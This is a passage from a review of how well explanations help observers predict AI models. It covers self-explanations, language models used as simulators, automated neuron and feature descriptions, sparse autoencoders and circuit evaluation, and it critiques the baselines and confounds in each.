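Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Even if that is true, an explanation that helps people predict isn't necessarily faithful. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of their age and an abnormal heart tracing. A reader who knows little about cardiology learns some from this, and will predict the model better if its answers broadly follow medical knowledge. That would happen even if the model had relied on a different symptom that usually occurs alongside those two. In their January paper, Hong and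 Roth accept that an explanation can improve prediction without faithfully describing the model's internal process.

One reply is that users mostly need to know what a model will do, so a rule that predicts its behaviour is useful however the model computes its answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Self-CTRL*. After they trained a model to write rules that matched its own behaviour, an outside model could use the rules to predict the trained model's refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. They also tried keeping the rules fixed and training the model to follow them. Both methods make a model's statements about itself more reliable, but neither requires the model to know how it computes its answers.

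This is enough for many uses, but only if the rule still works on inputs unlike those tested. Someone who took GPT-5.2's stated principle about active measures literally would have predicted the wrong action once the victims changed. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether their results would apply to a model that had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

The claim about privileged self-knowledge also needs a stricter comparison, because the borrowed explanations came from models describing themselves, not trying to explain the target model. An outside model that had studied hundreds of the target's answers might explain the target better than the target explains itself. There is also some evidence that models know little about their own behaviour. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models to edit an input just enough to change their own answer.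 Telling the models to first predict their response to each edit made little difference, and their predictions were often wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better at this kind of task, but that one type of prompt made the edits less faithful while making them look more like human reasoning.

Swapping explanations is the most useful control so far, and it would be more informative on inputs where the two models disagree. Suppose two models give the same answer to 85% of the altered inputs. General knowledge of the topic is often enough to predict both models on those, so an advantage of 1.2 points overall could be as large as 8 points on the other 15%. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the short time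 in the job, while Claude's cited low pay, an entry-level position, age and education. When the altered record had a longer time in the job and more education, the models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted correctly from the model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

Researchers can also give the baseline group relevant facts about the topic, so that an explanation improves on the baseline only if it adds information about the model. Or they can plant a cause that knowledge of the topic wouldn't reveal, such as a hint in the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, and ask the simulator to predict whether the answer would change without the hint. But success with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method for training models to explain themselves that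 gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

Both swap experiments used language models as simulators, which already contain a good deal of knowledge about medicine, history and the other topics involved. People who know less about these topics could gain more from any competent explanation, even one by the wrong model, so the swap matters even more in a study with human participants.

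## Replacing human participants with language models

Researchers use machines as simulators mainly because people are slow and expensive. For *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), ten people worked 40 hours each on 1,848 prompts to provide predictions to compare with a language model's. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation and prompt for about $7. At 20 predictions each, that is roughly 490,000 predictions, over 200 times the number of responses Hase and Bansal collected. Some explanations are also too numerous for people to check, such as automatically written descriptions of every neuron in a language model.

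Researchers who only want to choose between explanations need a language model's scores to rank them in the same order as people's scores would. To claim that an explanation is useful to people, they also need the language model's improvement with the explanation to come from something people can do. Agreement between several language models doesn't establish either condition, because the models may share abilities or habits that people lack. Comparison with human data is the best evidence, but few studies include it.

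### Students trained on explanations

Pruthi and colleagues used highlighted words to help train student models to imitate a classifier of film reviews. They trained some students to attend to the highlighted words and others to predict which words would be highlighted. Highlights based on the classifier's own attention weights helped most, raising accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points for students built on BERT. Integrated Gradients was usually second, and LIME helped these students little. The rankings of explanation methods agreed moderately across students and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

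Pruthi and colleagues' test with crowdworkers found no significant differences, so it didn't confirm this ranking, but it was also too small to refute it. With 1,000 training reviews, attention beat LIME by 2.6 points for one of the student models. Detecting a difference that small in people would take about 5,000 independent responses per group, and the test had about 200. The student models also learned from at least 1,000 reviews, while each person saw only 40.

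The students' test was also easier to pass without learning much about the classifier. The classifier labeled 93.5% of reviews correctly, and the students' test reviews came from its ordinary test set, so a student that had only learned to judge reviews correctly would have scored about 93.5%. The highlights may have helped partly by showing students which words express an opinion. The human test avoided this problem by using balanced items.

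### Agents that see what a participant would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a separate model, called an agent, on the information a participant would get. The agent sees explanations during the test as well. Its accuracy measures how much the explanations reveal about the right answer.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether raising one column would raise the output, and detecting a fault in the model's training data (missing ages filled in with the average). The human results for the first task came from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people per group, who each answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions.

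| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | none | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 93.5% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 99.8% | 81.9% |
| Predict the direction of change | none | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Detect the data fault | none | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
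| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

(A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate curve for each column, and the curves serve as the explanation. The agents' figures are for 32 training examples in the first task, 16 in the second, and 1,000 data points per question in the third.)

Wherever the agents had a large advantage with one explanation, people did too. But the first comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human figures combine Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests on tabular data, and people couldn't see explanations during the forward test. The agents could, so their 99.8% for LIME probably reflects leakage.

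The new experiments are better evidence, because people and agents got the same information. They also show how far people's accuracy can diverge from agents'. LIME's weights made the direction of change almost obvious, yet people averaged only 69.4%, because some learned to use the weights and others didn't. People who saw SHAP scores did significantly worse than chance. They may have wrongly taken a positive score to mean that raising the column's value would raise the output. The agent learned from the correct answers, so it could learn to disregard a misleading score. An agent's accuracy therefore shows whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether people will misread it.

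Chen and colleagues recommend using agents to screen explanations before a human study and relying only on large differences. This seems right given their results.

### Language models that read the explanations

A language model can take an explanation as text input, so researchers don't have to train a new simulator for each test. But its training may have covered the subject well enough for it to predict the explained model's outputs accurately without learning anything about that model.

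Mills and colleagues tried to prevent this by using questions without an agreed answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. They explained two small language models, with GPT-4 as the simulator. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the explained model's probability of answering yes, either with or without explanations. It then predicted the probability for the test question, which contained new combinations of details and some details that never appeared in the examples. If $y$ is the model's probability of answering yes and $\tilde{y}$ is the prediction, the error is

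$$D = y\log\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

A perfect prediction gives zero. Predicting 0.6 when the probability is 0.8 gives about 0.09.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: similar questions with different answers, the model's own written reasons, attention weights and Integrated Gradients. None reliably reduced the average error. Without explanations, the error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With them, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

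They then tested whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation at all by replacing the explained model with a simple formula whose weights they knew. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of the formula, and 0.16 with the weights. This is a useful control, though GPT-4's predictions had much more room to improve for the formula than for the language models.

The ten human participants answered questions on five of the twelve topics. Overall, neither they nor GPT-4 did clearly better with any of the explanations. This agreement is only weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people, because two tests that were too insensitive to detect small benefits would also agree. The results differed on hiring questions, where written reasons and lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic,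 perhaps because it had already learned from the examples what a person would have learned from the explanations. Mills and colleagues therefore think their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to rate a useless one as useful.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*. They repeated a published experiment on causal and "what if" explanations, replacing the human participants with seven language models. The models' answers led to most of the original conclusions, but agreement with the human results depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers.

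Poché and colleagues cite this study to support using language models as simulators. The study covers one experiment and two kinds of explanation, and some of its questions were about how helpful an explanation seemed. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods in *ConSim* as language models do.

*ConSim* tests concept explanations of text classifiers. In the full version, the simulator is told which concepts matter for each class and studies 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them. It then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. Of the methods for finding concepts, the non-negative factorisation that CRAFT uses did best, followed by sparse autoencoders (networks trained to represent a model's internal activity with a few active features at a time) and independent component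 analysis. Two older techniques, PCA and SVD, did worse than no explanation. GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models produced similar rankings.

But these concepts made no detectable difference when the simulator saw the real class names. They helped only when Poché and colleagues hid the names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0".

### Simulators that already know the task

Poché and a partly different team investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026. They repeated the *ConSim* procedure on six datasets, with 50 random selections of texts for each classification problem. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts. Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of the non-negative factorisation again did better than giving no explanation, while PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom.

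They also tested attributions and written rationales with four simulators. For Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, concepts generally added only one to three points to accuracy. Of these three, only Qwen improved significantly with attributions, and none did with rationales. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest simulator, did significantly worse with attributions, rationales and two of the three kinds of concept prompt. LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods, but no two methods differed significantly.

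The team then gave the simulators only a description of the task and the class names, without explanations or any of the classifier's outputs. The simulators' predictions still matched the classifier's on more than 70% of texts in several datasets.

This is surprisingly high for a balanced test. If $a_r$ and $a_w$ are again the simulator's accuracy on the classifier's correct outputs and on its errors, a score of 0.7 means

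$$\tfrac{1}{2}a_r + \tfrac{1}{2}a_w = 0.7, \qquad a_w = 1.4 - a_r \ge 0.4$$

because $a_r$ can't exceed 1. The simulator must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have predicted half of the errors.

A simulator that always gave the right label would score only 50%, so to score higher, the simulators must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. This is plausible because a biography that leads one language model to confuse a surgeon with a physician may well mislead another in the same way, and some apparent mistakes may come from wrong labels in the dataset.

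On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators solved the original task instead of predicting the classifier's output. When given only the class names, all four gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, but across all prompts they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time.

Adding examples and explanations changed few answers. On average, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts. Very different concepts could also produce the same score. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Qwen averaged 71.2% with both methods. The gains were clearest for hard distinctions between emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

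Telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output, even where its own answer would differ, generally lowered its scores. These results don't prove that the simulators failed to use the explanations, which may have contained little new information for them.

### When the explanation names the class

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from using them to solve the task, but the simulator then has to work out what each label means, and an explanation can help just by revealing this. To test this, the team added an explanation that only named the predicted class. For example, when the classifier's output was "Class_0", the explanation gave the concept "surgeon".

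This explanation was only 0.2 points better than no explanation when the real class names were visible. When the names were hidden, it beat every real concept method, although it contains nothing about how the classifier works. On average, it scored 2.2 points higher than sparse autoencoders and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

Based on these figures, explanations from sparse autoencoders beat no explanation by 11.6 points when the class names were hidden. Much of that gain probably came from working out what the labels meant, because words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify a class almost as well as its name. A third of these comparisons used prompts without examples, so a simulator without an explanation could only guess what each label meant. The original *ConSim* gains with hidden names may have the same cause. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the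 problem, because synonyms also identify the classes.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including many classifier errors in the test and comparing explanations with a baseline that reveals only the labels. Researchers should use several simulators, favour the more capable ones and report each one's results separately. They should also repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates, report the size of each effect as well as its significance, and choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from prior knowledge.

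The last recommendation, on the choice of task, matters most. Half the texts in this study were ones the classifier got wrong, and simulators could still score over 70% from the class names alone. More capable simulators may use explanations better, but they are also likely to know the task better. The study's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so larger models might give different results.

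### Which of these problems people share

People also answer from their own knowledge of the task. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people without explanations predicted a network's correct outputs far better than its errors. A person who learned that Class_0 meant "surgeon" could also use that to decode the labels. Studies with human participants therefore need the same controls.

Machines don't share people's limits on memory and attention, however. A language model can have all 20 examples in its prompt while it predicts, but Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember what they had learned from 16. Machines can also add up many small word weights, which people in Arora and colleagues' study couldn't do in their heads. This may be part of why explanations helped language-model judges much more than they helped people in Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations.

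Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tried to build human cognitive limits into the simulator. Their artificial user was a decision tree with at most two questions in a row, and its inputs were rounded to one significant figure. One version, meant to represent people under pressure, could add up the effects of only the two largest attributions. The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of explanation, which the researchers then tested on people.

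Seven of the 17 differences held among the 156 people who passed a comprehension check, and none was significant in the opposite direction. The simulation had predicted five differences for forward simulation under time pressure, the condition that tested the attention limit, but none was significant among the human participants. The human test had only about ten people per group, so it could easily have missed real differences. But Nofshin and colleagues had chosen test questions likely to show the predicted effects, which made agreement more likely.

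When they looked only at the better-performing half of each group, 13 of the 17 differences held. They conclude that the simulation matches high-performing users. That may be true, but selecting people by their scores after the test narrows the spread within each group, which makes differences look more significant than they are. The selection also left only about five people per group.

People sometimes did better than the artificial user. In one task, they had to decide whether a model had used a forbidden feature. Many inferred that an attribution of exactly zero meant it hadn't, while the decision tree learned a cutoff that was too high. So an explanation that fails to help a trained agent may still help people, who can use knowledge the agent lacks. A prompted language model's failure is even weaker evidence that an explanation won't help people, because the model may have had little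 left to learn or may not have used the explanation.

A machine's success shows that an explanation contains usable information, provided that prior knowledge and leakage can't account for the score. Finding out whether people can use that information requires a human test, which is practical only when the expected difference is large. In Chen and colleagues' second task, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 39 points, and 20 people per group were enough to detect a benefit. In the 2026 study, sparse autoencoders led the other concept methods by only 1.3 to 1.8 points with real class names. Confirming a 1.5-point lead in people would take roughly 15,500 independent responses per method.

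## Predicting the activity of neurons and learned features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already run simulation tests in which the simulator predicts the activity of one internal part of a network instead of the network's output. That part is usually a neuron, which combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and passes that on to later neurons. In an image network, researchers often average a feature map, the grid of activations for one visual pattern, and treat it as one unit.

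Someone looking at a photograph of a fox knows what label a classifier should give it, but has little idea how strongly the photograph will activate a particular unit in a middle layer. Participants' knowledge of the right answer, which confounded many earlier experiments, is therefore much less of a problem when they predict a unit's activity.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Feature visualization is a popular way to explain a unit. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, which produces a synthetic image of what the unit responds to most. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these images help people predict a unit's activity.

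In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. In two of the three conditions, they also saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were synthetic images in one condition and ordinary photographs in the other. Ten people familiar with image networks judged 45 units of Inception V1, a network from 2014, in every condition.

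Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with neither. They also answered about four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people tested on 80 other units were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than people without experience of neural networks.

The synthetic images look very helpful against a baseline of 50%, but they did worse than photographs that strongly activate a unit, by 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second. The photographs are the baseline comparable to most forward-simulation studies, where the no-explanation groups also saw examples of inputs and the model's responses to them.

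The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, which seems right. A bigger weakness is that participants could choose correctly by general resemblance. If all nine reference images show dogs, choosing the photograph with a dog will usually work, even for someone who can't tell whether the unit responds to ears, fur or grass.

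### Covering part of the picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which resemblance was much less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different area. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the picture mattered.

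Fifty crowdworkers in each of five conditions judged 18 pairs of copies. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with three other kinds of reference image. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%.

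One group saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and did about as well as the group that saw nine photographs. This comparison comes closest to measuring an explanation gain, and it shows no sign of one. Each average is uncertain by 3 to 5 points, so a small benefit is still possible. The squares were also too large to separate an eye from the face around it, which is the kind of fine distinction that advocates of feature visualization say it reveals.

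### Larger networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether units in newer and larger networks are easier to understand. They used Borowski and colleagues' task to test nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers took part, and about 30 people judged each of 84 randomly chosen units per network.

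People were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than Inception V1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine networks.

They then made the test harder for two of the networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the test photographs came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. These were still unusually strong activations, since only about 1% of images activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Units that were easy to predict in the original test weren't reliably easy in this one.

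Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the two test photographs also differed less in how much they activated the unit. The experiment had no group without reference images, so it doesn't show how much the references still helped. But it does show that 80% accuracy on extreme images is weak evidence of how well people can predict a unit's activity on less extreme ones.

Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing a language model with 300,000 neurons would cost over $1 million.

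### Descriptions written and scored by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the whole process to GPT-4. They used it to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, in four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of texts and record the neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word).
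2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts that activated the neuron most, with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and some other excerpts, and ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted one, the score is

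$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A neuron might respond only to "2000" even though its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". This case builds on an example in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

| Token | In | 2000 | prices | rose | , | then | fell | in | 2001 | . |
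|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The top of the fraction is 48 and the bottom is 72, so the score is 0.67. If the sentence had ended with "in spring", GPT-4 would have predicted 10 for "2000" and zero for everything else, and the score would have been a perfect 1. (It doesn't matter that the prediction is 10 and the real activation is 6, because correlation ignores scale.)

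In practice, most scores were low. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores also dropped steeply when the explained model was larger.

These results are from 2023, and descriptions have improved since. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose several competing descriptions and test each one on prompts written for the purpose. The agent's final descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt.

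### From neurons to features

A neuron may also score badly because no short description fits it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent ideas as combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ from one layer of the explained model as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

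Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across the layer, and $z_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers call each pattern a feature and $z_i$ its activation. Training pushes the sum to match $x$ closely while keeping almost all $z_i$ at zero. The autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had up to 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

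Predicting an activation for every token is slow with so many features. It also mainly tests how strongly a feature responds, although a typical feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of texts. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced simpler tests. In detection scoring, a language model is given the description and a short text, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated that describing 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

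Detection tests usually contain a much higher share of active texts than ordinary writing does, which makes a good score easy to misread. A judge who uses the description to recognise 90% of the active texts, and wrongly accepts 10% of the inactive ones, scores 90% on a balanced test. But if the feature is active in one text in 10,000, only about one in 1,100 of the texts the judge accepts will activate it.

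### What the tested inputs leave out

Bills and colleagues calculated their main scores on a mixture of strongly activating excerpts and random ones. Huang and colleagues showed how an inaccurate description can get a perfect score on such a mixture. GPT-4's predictions covered ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a share $q$ of random excerpts mention "2001", the chance that at least one of the five exposes the mistake about that year is

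$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

For $q = 0.001$, this is 0.5%, ignoring the top excerpts, which could also mention 2001. Detection scoring has the same problem if the inactive texts are random. Even with 50 of them, there is only a 5% chance that any mentions the year.

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description, and the researchers searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its description, and the description fitted 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

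This test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. If a neuron responded strongly to weekdays and faintly to Philadelphia, the description "days of the week" would lose points. OpenAI had claimed only that descriptions with a score of 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But someone who wants to know what a neuron does will probably read "days of the week" as a claim about all of its activations.

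Many human evaluations have a similar problem. Raters often see only the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only how many of the activating inputs the description covers. On that test, "an object" would score very well for almost any unit in an image network.

Showing raters a random sample of all inputs would fix this, but very few of those inputs would activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead sampled the most informative inputs more often and corrected the score for the uneven sampling. They estimate that this made the evaluation about 30 times cheaper. In a later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final design uses three raters and 180 inputs per neuron.

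Some descriptions are also too vague to test. Huang and colleagues found that over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. They suggested using a more formal language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Semantic Regexes*, where descriptions follow a fixed structure, somewhat like a search pattern. These descriptions were as accurate as ordinary sentences but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they helped people accurately understand what a language model's features respond to.

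### Features that are active but have no effect

A neuron can respond to years even if the model doesn't use it when computing with years. Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses such neurons by swapping activations between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If the model gets the year from a neuron, copying that neuron's activation from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

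No single neuron they tried could change an answer in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen using their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones. Number-related neurons did somewhat better.

The descriptions didn't identify the neurons that mattered. When Huang and colleagues instead selected neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words, groups of the same size had much larger effects. An effect spread over many neurons would explain why single neurons had no effect, but not why groups chosen by their descriptions did poorly.

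Bills and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In what they call ablation scoring, GPT-4's predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones while the model runs. If $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the average change this causes in the model's output probabilities, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation, the score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

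A score of 1 means the model behaves exactly as it would with the real activations. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation score, which takes less compute, was a reasonable substitute, and they mostly used it.

But ablation scoring doesn't require the description to cover the neuron's effect. GPT-4 uses the description to predict when the neuron is active, and running the explained model with those predicted activations produces the effect on the output. A person could therefore learn from the description exactly when the neuron will be active without knowing how it affects the output.

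Later methods more directly evaluate descriptions of how a feature affects a model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation, although the kind of text that activates it is hard to describe. They score descriptions of such effects by artificially strengthening the feature while the model writes. A judge should find a good description more likely after reading the resulting text than after reading the model's normal text. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes a score based on which next words a feature makes more or less likely, along with descriptions that connect the input to this effect.

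Both are closer to forward simulation, because they involve the model's output. But in Paulo and colleagues' version, the judge reasons backwards from the text to the description, so a high score doesn't show that someone with only the description could predict the text.

### How much the scores depend on the test

A score that measures how well a description fits a feature shouldn't change much when researchers pick different example texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the intraclass correlation for Pythia-160M, a small language model. A value of 1 would mean every feature kept the same score, and a value near 0 means the scores hardly distinguish one feature from another.

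| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Detection was the most stable overall. With simulation and detection, the ten best features under two random choices of examples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A feature's score can reasonably differ between Wikipedia and computer code, but it shouldn't depend on which examples are randomly drawn from the same texts. These scores are often used to compare autoencoder designs, but the design made less difference than the procedure did.

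Too little data may explain some of this. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection, or about 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Rare features would have had few examples in the smaller samples.

Besides taking shortcuts based on what it already knows about the subject, a language model can find clues in how software builds the test items. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features. Texts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive texts, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

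This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks, since Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy hardly changed when Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks. Chen concludes that we can learn little about a description from the level of its published score, but doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong.

Chen also used a good control, shuffled descriptions, which work like placebo explanations. On newly built items, Llama 3.1 8B's predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.19 with the real ones when it read the right descriptions and 0.02 when it read the shuffled ones. So the descriptions contain information about particular features.

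A harder objection is that a high score shows that someone could predict a feature's activity, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Chen cites two 2026 studies in which sparse autoencoders scored about as well as normal when the explained model had random parameters or when the features were random directions. A network that has learned nothing still passes on information about which words are in its input, so some of its features may respond to particular words and be easy to describe.

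### Circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers ultimately want to explain how features work together. A circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to carry out a particular task. An attribution graph maps which features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups the features in such graphs and describes them automatically.

Good descriptions of individual features may not be enough to read attribution graphs correctly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that two features can activate on similar texts and seem to make the same next words more likely, yet affect the model differently. It also reports finding no independent audit of how faithful these graphs are.

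A single search of arXiv for work since January 2025 found no study in which people used a circuit or an attribution graph to predict a model's behaviour, though it may have missed one.

An automated test gives some idea of how well people could do. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied circuits in GPT-2 small for a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers normally check a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and seeing whether the model can still do the task. Zhang found that the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the full model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

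If half the test items were model errors, as in Hase and Bansal's study, a person who followed one of these circuits perfectly would predict between 54% and 71% of the model's answers. Someone who knew nothing about the circuit and always predicted the correct name would score 50%.

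## What simulation tests can require of mechanistic interpretability

Researchers designed most simulation tests for attribution methods and written explanations. The case for holding mechanistic interpretability to the same standard can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who understands a mechanism inside a model can predict something about the model better than before.
2. A controlled simulation test can detect that improvement.
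3. Attribution methods looked convincing but often failed such tests.
4. So a claim about a mechanism should improve people's predictions on unseen inputs, compared with a baseline.

### Does understanding a mechanism improve prediction?

Many interpretability researchers already accept something like this. *Evaluating Explanations: An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a definition that requires valid mechanistic explanations to yield testable predictions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate a model. They rated four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention maps, and found that none met all three standards. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements,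 and don't cover circuits.

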